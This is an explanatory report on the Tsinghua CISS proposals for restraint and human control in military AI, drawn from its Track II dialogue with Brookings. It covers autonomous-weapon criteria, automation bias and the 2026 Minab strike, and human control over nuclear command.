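# Tsinghua CISS's proposals for governing military uses of AI

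## CISS, its dialogue with Brookings, and the documents that contain the proposals

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its members have proposed limits on the military use of artificial intelligence. They want states to show restraint in building and using AI-enabled weapons, keep people in control of those weapons, rule out a few uses, and leave nuclear weapons under human control. The proposals are spread across essays, reports and glossaries from 2020 to 2026, and most of them came from unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

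CISS's list of its research reports includes no text entitled 人工智能军事应用治理原则 ("Principles for governing military applications of AI"). The similarly named *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2022) comes from a different group, the Defense AI and Arms Control Network. It is a draft list of fifteen principles, one of which forbids lethal autonomous weapons outright. In Fu and Allen's *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, argued that a global consensus on a total ban would be hard to reach. Attributing the network's list to CISS would therefore misrepresent CISS's position on a ban.

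There is no single authoritative text of CISS's proposals, so "CISS proposes" can mean that both delegations to the talks accepted an idea, that the Chinese team put it to the Americans, or that one scholar wrote it in an essay.

### The centre and its AI team

Tsinghua established CISS on 7 November 2018, and the centre began its AI project the following year. Before joining the centre, Fu had been a vice minister of foreign affairs, an ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, and chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of China's legislature, according to the biography printed with her *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*.

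The AI team includes people from outside Tsinghua. CISS's interim report on the talks (2024) names seventeen members. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. Li Qiang directs a military law institute, and Liu Wei runs a laboratory on human-computer interaction. Most of the others work on international relations or security. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", without indicating where they work.

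CISS also does research for the state. Its description of itself at the back of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) mentions projects commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. It is hard to judge from outside how far this shapes the AI proposals. Authors in that position are unlikely to stray far from official policy, but their papers are not statements of it.

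### The talks with Brookings

Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue while at Brookings, described its origins at Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Around 2018, people in both Washington and Beijing often talked of an AI arms race. The AI program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go sooner than most people expected, and the two governments hardly spoke to each other about what such systems might do in war. Meserole had the usual fear about arms races, that each side builds because the other is building and they end in a conflict neither wanted. With AI, each side also has a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up if it believes that the other does not understand how AI systems fail. So before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos on how they thought the technology could go wrong.

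At the same event, Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, gave the Chinese account of the dialogue. In July 2019 Tsinghua's World Peace Forum held a session on AI, and afterwards Brookings approached Fu about a bilateral dialogue. The first round took place in Beijing that October, and the second in Munich in February 2020. The third took place online in October 2020 because of the pandemic. Zhu Rongsheng, a CISS researcher, counted five rounds by December 2021 in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021), a report on the dangers of military AI and how China and the United States might cooperate against them. By February 2024 there had been nine.

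Fu started the project with John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. By January 2025, Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, had led the American delegation for about two years. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, moderated that month's webinar and has taken part in the talks for seven years. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's philanthropy, funded the project.

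The teams have usually met twice a year, in third countries when they met in person. They kept their findings confidential until December 2020. Two working groups later took on slower work, one comparing terminology and the other designing scenarios. According to Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at the Hoover Institution, the scenarios were at first simple hypotheticals that the American and Chinese sides took turns proposing. Later the organisers mixed the delegations, putting Chinese and American experts on the same team to try to stop an AI-related accident from turning into a war. Schneider made sure the script did not reveal which country had caused the accident. Each side tended to write scenarios about the dangers that worried it most.

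The talks have moved away from their early focus on weapons. The first three rounds covered which targets should be off limits, how to keep force proportionate and under human oversight, which data nobody should use or corrupt, and what part the two countries should play in making rules. CISS (2024) reported that the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, included a session on the prospects of AI companies, with a speaker from the American developer Anthropic. The eleventh, in Venice that October, opened with the risks of advanced AI, according to CISS (2024). The twelfth met in Munich in February 2025. At the thirteenth, in Dubai in November 2025, the experts discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to CISS (2025). The fourteenth, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, is the latest that CISS has reported. CISS (2026) gave its main topics as "loss of control" over AI systems, the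 grading of risks, and misuse by non-state actors.

Nuclear weapons stayed on the agenda in those last two rounds. Most of the joint findings on conventional weapons, though, predate ChatGPT, and the two teams do not seem to have added much to them in public since. When Brookings summarised the findings in April 2024, the passage on the laws of war repeated Allen's 2020 wording almost exactly.

### What a Track II dialogue can commit anyone to

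Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who do not speak for their governments. Their agreements do not commit governments, and sometimes do not commit even the participants' own institutions. Allen wrote in 2020 that the shared understandings were those of the American and Chinese experts and not necessarily of the two states. David Edelman, a former US official on the American team, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can take up an idea or reject it.

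Deniability also makes the format useful. Participants can try out a position without their government having to defend it and, unlike serving officials, they have time for long studies. Governments learn the results in several ways. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, wrote that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Former officials also talk to their old colleagues. A participant in a separate US-China series, which met in Thailand in May 2024, told DefenseScoop that this could be as informal as a debrief "over a beer" (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*). The line between official and unofficial is not always clear. One of the two moderators of the terminology session in Bali worked at the US National Defense University, which is part of the Pentagon.

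It is harder to establish whether the dialogue has influenced governments. Kahl pointed with pride to November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle the experts had already agreed on. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having helped, but officials on both sides could have arrived at the same principle without it. Xiao said the experts had built understanding and trust among themselves, but that tension between the two countries had kept progress "limited" and each new round of sanctions made the meetings harder to hold. The governments have since returned to direct talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) includes the Chinese foreign ministry's account of a September 2026 agreement to set up an official AI dialogue.

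### The documents

Fu and Allen published their essays side by side under one title, but each signed only one. Some sentences state what both teams accepted, others describe what "the Chinese side" suggested, and the rest are the author's own argument. Fu moves between these with little warning, so readers have to check the subject of each sentence. Zhu's report is simpler. It draws on the dialogue but has one named author, and it is dated 14 December 2021, a day after China submitted an official position paper on military AI at the United Nations.

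The interim report of April 2024 is CISS's own account of what the experts on both sides concluded. Brookings published its commentary at almost the same time, and the two differ in emphasis on terminology. CISS reported that it had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and that 25 had reached "joint interpretation"; Xiao and Zhu called this a consensus. According to the Brookings commentary, for at least the first six terms, the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published and did not look for a shared one.

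The glossaries support the American description. In 2021, Zhu had suggested a common US-China glossary of AI, modelled on an earlier one for nuclear security. The teams instead produced parallel glossaries, one by each side, as the catalogue entry for Brookings' half shows. The terminology working group wrote the first Chinese volume, CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), which takes its definition of "weapons and equipment" from the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary. A second followed in March 2025, after the teams had exchanged 20 terms about AI risk and each had defined nine of them. A third, on "loss of control", came out in January 2026. The entries in these volumes show how Chinese experts use the terms, and the Americans may use them differently.

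The remaining two documents contain work by individual authors. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) replied to a proposal by Melanie Sisson, a member of the American delegation, on how to decide which military uses of AI to govern first. Brookings published it together with Sisson's half of the exchange. The June 2026 collection contains five essays by members of the Chinese team. Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote the one closest to this report's subject, an essay on competition and cooperation in military AI.

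| Date | Document | Author | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* | Fu and Allen | Two individual essays; joint only where the author reports agreement between the teams |
| December 2021 | Report on the challenges of military AI | Zhu | Individual |
| April 2024 | Interim report on the dialogue | CISS | Chinese team's account of joint findings |
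| 2024 to January 2026 | Three glossaries, beginning with the volume on weapons terms | CISS | Chinese team; Brookings publishes its own |
| November 2025 (date on CISS's website) | Reply to Sisson on military AI | Xiao | Individual |
| June 2026 | Collection of five essays | Xiao and colleagues | Individual essays |

### Basic terms

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon system in which AI performs some function, such as finding, selecting or attacking targets. A missile that uses AI to steer itself towards a ship is an AI-enabled weapon even if an officer picked the ship and gave the order to fire. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Chinese and American definitions of autonomy differ, and Xiao and Zhu reported that the experts still disagreed about the boundary between autonomy and intelligence.

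A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions but does not fire weapons, and a commander formally makes the decision. Fu still saw a danger, because a rival could contaminate the training data and cause the system to produce false reconnaissance, on which the commander would then base the decision. This makes it difficult to define precisely what counts as human control, the requirement that people can direct, judge and stop a system's use of force. CISS uses the word "restraint" (克制) for the limits that a state voluntarily puts on its own development, deployment and use of military AI.

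Two rules from the laws of war recur throughout the documents. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and to aim only at the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm excessive to the military gain. Fu also used proportionality in a second sense, taken from the law on when states may use force, which requires force in self-defence to match the seriousness of the attack that provoked it. A strike that harms no civilians meets the first standard of proportionality but may still fail the second if it is a far too severe response to a border incident.

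NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. It covers far more than the launch decision, so a promise that humans will make that decision doesn't settle what AI may do in the rest of NC3.

A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that rivals will misread each other, but does not limit their weapons. The classic example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Dong Ting of CISS recalled in the 2026 collection that during the Cuban missile crisis, one message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, which let their leaders explain themselves sooner without removing any missiles.

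## Restraint, human control and prohibited uses of conventional weapons

In 2020, Fu called for limits on what AI-enabled weapons may attack, how much damage they may cause and how far they may act without human involvement, but not for a total ban. Most of her proposals go further than a confidence-building measure such as a hotline.

### The case for limits short of a ban

In the pair of essays by Fu and Allen, Fu did not dispute the moral argument for a ban, that weapons should not hold power over human life, but she doubted that states would agree to a ban. Negotiations would be slow, and she thought militarisation was "all but inevitable" at the rate AI was developing. A campaign for a total ban could therefore leave the weapons unregulated for years. States have already accepted the UN Charter and the laws of war, so Fu proposed starting with what those rules require of a weapon that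 uses AI.

In January 2023 Zhu and two co-authors reviewed the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Thirteen developing countries wanted a binding prohibition, while the United States and its allies preferred voluntary good practices. Zhu and her co-authors thought a new treaty protocol was possible but doubted that it could impose strict human control, a forecast that has held up fairly well.

Fu worried about weapons that cannot confine their strikes, about training data that is biased or corrupted by an enemy, and about machines' lack of common sense. As examples, Zhu's 2021 report cited an argument by Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield that an autonomous weapon might kill a civilian who picks up a gun with no intention of attacking, because the machine cannot judge intent. It also cited a wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which China and the United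 States deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia, lost control of a fast-moving crisis and ended up in a limited war. The wargame illustrates how such a war might start, but a single game is not enough to estimate how likely one is.

Zhu also reported the American argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by hitting their targets more precisely. Limits based on existing law could preserve that benefit by restricting only weapons that can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. These limits would work only if someone could test how reliably a weapon makes that distinction. Fu was unsure whether existing AI could make it reliably enough.

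### Fu's proposals and the points both teams affirmed

Both teams discussed "off-limits areas" for AI-enabled weapons. Allen asked whether such weapons need new restrictions on attacking specific targets, and whether there should be geographic "AI-free zones". Neither he nor Fu gave examples. Zhu and his co-authors later suggested dams, power stations and hospitals, and noted that the major powers had not agreed on them. The laws of war already protect hospitals, so a list would add most if it kept AI-enabled weapons away from such places altogether, which would prevent deaths there from recognition errors.

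Fu also wanted states to prohibit decision aids "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would ban every decision-support system in service, because she argued in the same essay that AI cannot accurately reflect human responsibility. She may have meant systems that recommend an action without estimating what could go wrong. But a system could appear to meet that standard just by generating text. Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting software, already drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times. Fu gave no test for distinguishing a system that weighs risk from one that only produces text about it.

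Fu Ying's proposed limit on the scope of damage is meant to protect civilians and avoid provoking a larger war. She didn't specify a measure for it, such as a maximum area of operation. The Chinese experts also wanted a threshold for human involvement, because weapons "can hardly tell what attacks are necessary, appropriate and balanced", but Fu didn't report where they would set that threshold.

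Under the proposals, militaries should collect training data lawfully, gather enough of it, label it accurately and watch for contamination. These rules apply long before a battle. If engineers mislabel schools as barracks, an officer who later checks the system's output may be unable to tell.

The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by levels of autonomy, such as semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu hoped that clear levels would help secure the role of humans.

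Allen's list of what both teams affirmed is much shorter. They agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly distinction and proportionality, and that states should train developers and operators and hold them responsible for compliance. They also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue. In addition, the teams agreed on the need for more testing and for research into explainable AI.

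| Fu's proposal | Whose position, on Fu's account | Counterpart among Allen's affirmed points |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in military uses of AI | Both teams | None by that name |
| Off-limits areas | A topic of discussion | None; Allen lists it as a question |
| Ban on some decision aids | Unclear | None |
| Limits on the scope of damage | Unclear | Partly, through proportionality |
| Threshold for human involvement | Chinese experts | Human oversight or control, with no threshold |
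| Rules for training data | Fu's own argument | None; Allen lists it as a question |
| Five levels of autonomy | Chinese team | None |

A reader could easily take the two "unclear" entries for joint findings because they come directly after Fu's sentence on what both sides agreed, but Allen's list doesn't support that reading.

The two teams' accounts differ even on their agreement about human control. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds Its Third Session of CHINA-U.S. AI Security Dialogue* (2020), members agreed that people should always supervise AI throughout its autonomous decision-making. Allen's word "appropriate" is weaker, because it could allow a weapon that nobody supervises for part of its mission.

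### Zhu's restraint principle

A year later, Zhu's first recommendation was that states show restraint in developing, deploying and using weapons. He also wanted them to agree soon on minimum limits for military competition. Scholars had proposed many ways to classify AI-enabled weapons, including several that Chinese and American experts put forward at a Tsinghua forum on 4 December 2021. Zhu found that these schemes shared two prohibitions, one on machines that evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously, and the other on applying AI to nuclear weapons.

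This is Zhu's own reading of the schemes, which he did not present as an agreement between the delegations. His Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether the first prohibition covers only machines that both evolve and attack people. If it does, the prohibition would not cover a drone that attacks people using fixed software.

Zhu aimed most of his demands for restraint at the United States. He criticised it for putting AI on bombers that can carry nuclear weapons and for shifting its use of AI in cyberspace from defence to attack. As an example of good practice, he cited China's own account of how it keeps its nuclear forces safe. He did not name any conventional weapon that China should give up, and American officials would probably ask about that before accepting the principle.

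### China's criteria for unacceptable weapons

For a definition of a prohibited weapon, the CISS terminology group relied on the Chinese government. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the English edition of its first glossary, the group repeated five criteria from China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a submission to the UN talks. An "unacceptable" weapon:

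- carries enough force to kill;
- operates without human intervention throughout its task;
- cannot be stopped once it has started;
- kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) reports that China listed the same features in April 2018, when they described lethal autonomous weapons in general. By 2022 China applied them only to the worst class, and suggested a treaty to prohibit weapons that have all five. It added an "acceptable" class of weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as people always control them and can suspend them at any time. In 2018 the Chinese delegation wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the 2022 paper refers to prohibiting the weapons themselves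 and calls for self-restraint by states in research and development.

Kania objected that a ban on these terms could be merely symbolic and could implicitly legitimise everything outside it. The ban would not cover a weapon that has an off switch, or one that can distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. The 2022 paper did not fix this problem. China would give up very little under such a ban, because few commanders would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

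China defended its narrow criteria by arguing that a weapon with autonomy at some stages of an attack need not be indiscriminate, and that broad bans could deprive states of legitimate defences. That is a good reason to permit a gun that protects a ship from missiles, but it doesn't explain why a weapon must have all five faults before states prohibit it. Zhu's first prohibition would be broader, because it would cover a machine that evolves and attacks people, even if someone could switch the machine off.

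### What each side means by control

In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts used the Pentagon's definition, under which a weapon that selects and engages its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can override it. Under China's criteria, a weapon with a working override falls outside the unacceptable class. Negotiators who agreed to "ban autonomous weapons" could therefore mean very different weapons.

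The two groups also explained "meaningful human control" differently. The Chinese experts noted that it is not an official military term. They took it to mean that people confirm the machine's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it aims and before it strikes, and do not rely exclusively on its judgment. The American definition puts more weight on what operators know. It requires them to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful. It also requires proper training and a tested weapon.

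Tsinghua CISS uses a broader term, "controllability", which it equates with human control. It proposes that people should be able to direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate a system, and should bear final responsibility for it. It also calls for human judgment at every stage from research to use.

The entries on the chain of decision are harder to reconcile with this. In them, the AI system identifies the target and confirms that the laws of war permit an attack on it. A later step called "decision confirmation" reviews the decision for legality and risk, but the group did not specify that a person carries it out. The Chinese original is a little clearer about meaningful human control because it gives people the "final" confirmation (最后确认) at each critical point, although they would already have seen the AI system's answer by then.

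Li Qiang, the military lawyer on the Chinese team, defined "loss of control" in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which the centre released in January 2026. His definition covers AI systems in general. Control is lost when a system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene. Under the second condition, a weapon could hit the target its commander intended and still be out of control. The American entry also centres on people's inability to direct or oversee a system, and mentions deception and self-replication as possible causes.

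Li then suggested applying to AI, by analogy, two tests that lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as fund or equip it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. A commander who sends a swarm of drones to defend a valley would probably have overall control of the swarm, but would need to order each attack to have effective control. Li did not choose between the tests, although the choice would determine how much autonomy a weapon could have.

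### An illustration of the five levels

Fu named the five levels but did not define them. The last four names match those that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses for self-driving cars, so SAE's definitions can illustrate what Fu's levels might mean. A conditionally automated car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over. A highly automated car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped district.

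Suppose a ship has a gun for shooting down incoming missiles, like the American Phalanx. In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires at missiles without human approval, but only at fast objects heading for the ship, so it is highly automated. In manual mode, a sailor must approve each shot, so it is only partially automated.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It is partially automated if it sends video to an operator and waits for approval, and highly automated, like the gun in automatic mode, if it attacks any radar that matches a stored list.

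The captain who switched on the gun is aboard the ship and can switch it off in seconds, but whoever launched the radar-hunting drone approved an area and a type of target, perhaps an hour earlier, and may be unable to recall it. The label the two weapons share describes only how much of the task the machine performs. For each level, states would have to write separate rules on who approves a strike, what that person must know and whether anyone must still be able to call it off. They could also adopt China's suggestion to distinguish defensive from offensive weapons, which would at least put the gun and the drone in different categories.

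If nobody can recall it, the drone also falls between China's two classes. It is lethal, unsupervised and unstoppable, but it targets radars specifically and does not learn. It is not prohibited, because it has only three of the five required features. It isn't "acceptable" either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

### When approval becomes a formality

An officer who receives hundreds of mostly sound recommendations from a machine may begin to approve them without checking. This over-reliance is called automation bias. Zhu and his co-authors predicted in 2023 that faster wars would make people depend more on machines' advice, and that some would act on bad advice and cause an accident.

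The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made the danger more concrete. Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air Force Times. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Many people can work at once and planners can choose targets in advance, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on each target. Fourteen reviewers working around the clock, for example, could give each of 1,000 targets about twenty minutes. We would need records of who checked what to know whether approval was nominal.

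On that first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that its use had changed. According to a Los Angeles Times account of the investigation, relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not share information.

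Sources disagree about the part AI played. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound had probably been on a list that US Central Command built over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Just Security reported that investigators were considering human failure, an AI-assisted mapping system or some combination, although officials thought AI was unlikely to have played a role.

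It is therefore still unclear whether AI proposed or ranked the school as a target, and whether anyone verified the target before the launch. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation.

If Semafor's sources are right about Minab, several rounds of human review can pass a school as a military site when every reviewer relies on the same outdated record. That is a different concern about human control from automation bias, which the strike does not prove. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose model Claude was built into Maven, said that even if Claude had been used, the strike did not cross the company's red lines because "a human made that final call", Amnesty International USA reported. By that standard, a person's approval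 is enough, whatever the person knew. Human Rights Watch pointed to a stricter legal duty to take all feasible precautions against harming civilians.

CISS's definition of human control can be used to answer the charge that such control is empty, because it requires that people be able to evaluate the system and not rely exclusively on its judgment. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it does not meet this standard. Controllability also covers design and deployment, so a state could act before the officer's review, for instance by limiting how many targets the software sends to each reviewer. The Chinese government has raised the same concern. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a defence ministry spokesperson objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", which covers advice as well as weapons that fire by themselves.

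This answers the objection in principle, but the standard is still loose, because a reviewer could satisfy "exclusively" with a glance at a second screen. Fu's rules on data deal mainly with training, so they might not cover an old entry in a target list. The American requirement of "sufficient information" comes closer to addressing what seems to have gone wrong at Minab, though the Brookings experts did not define "sufficient" either. To stop approval from becoming a formality, the two sides would have to agree on details such as how many targets one person may review in an hour, or how old the intelligence behind each target may be.

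## Human control over nuclear weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command

The experts agreed that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and presidents of both countries have endorsed something close to this rule. It is shorter than anything the experts agreed on for conventional weapons, and it does not cover the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

### From a ban on AI to a rule about one decision

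The ban on applying AI to nuclear weapons that Zhu found in scholars' schemes in 2021 was broad. Taken literally, it could rule out AI in a missile's guidance system and perhaps in the radar that warns of an attack. The common understanding that the two delegations had reached by April 2024 was much narrower. Brookings reported that they agreed humans, not AI-enabled systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

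Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state television report, gives the same wording, along with a pledge to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The presidents left out the experts' point about who is accountable for the decision.

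Members of the Chinese team have since described the statement loosely. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian dates it to December 2024, a month late. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, describes it as a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which is broader than the presidents' commitment to human control over the decision to use them. If a president ordered a launch and the missile's software then picked its own target, the presidents' commitment would be met but Sun's principle would not.

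The main reason to think the dialogue influenced the two presidents is that the experts reached their understanding at least seven months earlier. Qi wrote that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gave no example.

However, the United States held this position before the dialogue began. Zhu cites Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, who said in September 2019 that humans would keep control of nuclear launch decisions. The first round took place in Beijing the following month, so Washington did not need the dialogue to persuade it. If the talks had an effect, they probably made Beijing more willing to endorse the principle publicly, but diplomacy between the governments may explain that instead. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, says Xi agreed after "a year of grinding diplomacy". Testimony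 from Chinese officials or Xi's briefing papers for Lima would help settle the question.

### How far the rule reaches into nuclear command

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thinks both sides should weigh the possible benefits of using it. He doesn't name any, but an obvious one would be recognising false alarms sooner, which would give leaders more time. He proposes breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risks at each one and agreeing on red lines.

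Sun does not carry out that exercise in his essay. The table below is a rough attempt at it, using the wording that Biden and Xi endorsed. Neither government has adopted this analysis.

| Step | What AI might do | Does the wording require human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor warning | Spot the heat of a missile launch in satellite data | No |
| Data fusion | Match the satellite's alert with radar tracks and intelligence reports | No |
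| Assessment | Estimate whether an attack is under way and who launched it | No |
| Options | List and rank possible responses | No |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Transmission | Route the order and check that it is genuine | Not explicitly |
| Launch | Carry out the order | In part: a machine may not launch on its own decision, but may execute a human one |

Suppose a satellite registers sunlight on clouds as five missile launches. The data-fusion software links the alert to an unrelated radar track, and the assessment software, trained on exercises in which such alerts were usually real, reports a probable attack. Another program ranks a prompt nuclear strike as the best response because the other options depend on the country's missiles surviving. The president has perhaps ten minutes, reads a one-page summary and orders the strike. This sequence complies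 with the rule that a human must make the final decision.

The later steps can fail too. If software altered the target list while passing on the order, the crews would carry out a different strike from the one the president chose.

Qi argues that the problem is more than "controlling the button", because AI is embedded at many points where people and machines work together. China and the United States therefore have to manage vast systems, not just a few tools. Qi also warns that leaders may rely too heavily on AI itself and on "AI-supported organizations or personnel".

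An American case that Chen recounts from a September 2026 CNN report illustrates that warning. An intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the US military came to treat the ship as a threat carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board it when an officer rechecked the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped produce the report. The case did not involve nuclear weapons or, as far as the account shows, any part of NC3. But a ban on AI inside NC3 would not stop a similar report from reaching a president, because the error would occur before the information entered NC3.

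Biden and Xi endorsed a narrower rule than the one the United States had already set for itself. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and assessment, while "executing" covers transmission and launch. The administration did not define "critical", so the scope of the commitment depends on which actions count.

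Red lines of the kind Sun wants could fill some of the gaps. For assessment, the two countries might agree not to raise the alert level of their nuclear forces until a person has checked the data from two independent sensors. For transmission, they might allow software to route an order but never to write or change one.

Such rules would be hard to negotiate and harder to verify. Sun himself expects little transparency about nuclear forces in the near term, and he would rather deepen the existing principle than rush into substantive military talks. CNAS wanted to move faster, with working-level talks where experts would "hammer out" what implementation means in practice. Fictional scenarios might get around some of the secrecy. The delegations already work through scenarios together, and they could discuss where an invented country should require a human check without revealing how their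 own warning systems work. These discussions could produce an agreed list of red lines, but not a way to verify compliance.

### Why people might still launch early

A second strike is a country's retaliation for a nuclear attack. As long as each side expects the other to be able to carry one out, neither gains by attacking first. Countries protect this ability partly by hiding nuclear weapons on submarines or on trucks that keep moving.

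Qi fears that AI will make nuclear forces harder to hide. Better reconnaissance and strike technology could let the stronger side find the other's forces, which would make a disarming attack "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker side, doubting that its weapons would survive, could then face a "use it or lose it" dilemma. Zhu reported a similar warning from RAND that countries that rely on retaliation might have to choose between attacking early and losing the war.

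Gains in tracking matter a great deal when tracking is already good. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average ten survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 38,000. If the attacker's chance rises to 99%, one survives on average, and the chance that none does is 37%. In practice the losses would not be independent, because a flaw in the launchers' camouflage could expose many at once, so total loss would be more likely than in this calculation.

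How close anyone is to 99% is a separate question. As evidence that AI is better at finding missile silos, Zhu cited a 2017 study that, judging by its title, detected Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. Missile-carrying trucks and submarines are much harder to track than silos, which stay in one place. Zhu also pointed out that leaders may overrate their own tracking ability. A government that wrongly believes it can always threaten its rival's nuclear forces may flaunt its strength and escalate a crisis.

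Human control over the launch decision does not solve this problem. Even if both leaders made every decision themselves, with accurate information, the weaker one could still conclude that firing first was safer.

Qi proposes a mutual promise of no first use. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. If the United States made the same promise and each country believed the other, the weaker side would have less reason to fear a disarming nuclear strike, and so less reason to launch early. Qi mentions the idea in one sentence and does not explain how the two countries could make such promises credible.

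The United States has considered a no-first-use policy and rejected it. In 2022 the Biden administration concluded that such a policy would carry "an unacceptable level of risk" because rivals were building non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies, some of which were particularly vulnerable to such attacks. Countries that rely on American protection, such as Japan and South Korea, might doubt that protection if the United States ruled out a nuclear response to anything short of a nuclear attack. American officials also question China's own no-first-use pledge. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have suggested that China might consider nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces.

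That suspicion exposes a gap in Qi's proposal. An attacker that could track launchers well enough could destroy them with conventional missiles without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The weaker side would still have to choose between using its nuclear weapons and losing them. A promise not to attack each other's nuclear forces by any means would address the problem more directly, but it would be no easier to verify.

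### The dispute over nuclear-capable aircraft

Zhu's complaint about American bombers was mainly about the B-2. The US Air Force was using AI on the B-2 and the F-35 fighter to improve their targeting and coordination with accompanying drones, while officials signalled that they would keep AI out of nuclear weapons.

This is weak as a charge of breaking a promise, because the officials Zhu quotes promised less than Zhu implies. Shanahan spoke about the launch decision, and Ashton Carter, a former defense secretary, said that only the president could order a nuclear strike. Better targeting software on a B-2 is compatible with both statements. Pentagon policy also limits autonomy in weapons generally. Directive 3000.09, as Qi summarises it, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials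 to approve certain autonomous weapons. Qi mentions no exemption for nuclear-capable aircraft, but the directive does not forbid AI on them either, so the United States openly permits what Zhu objects to.

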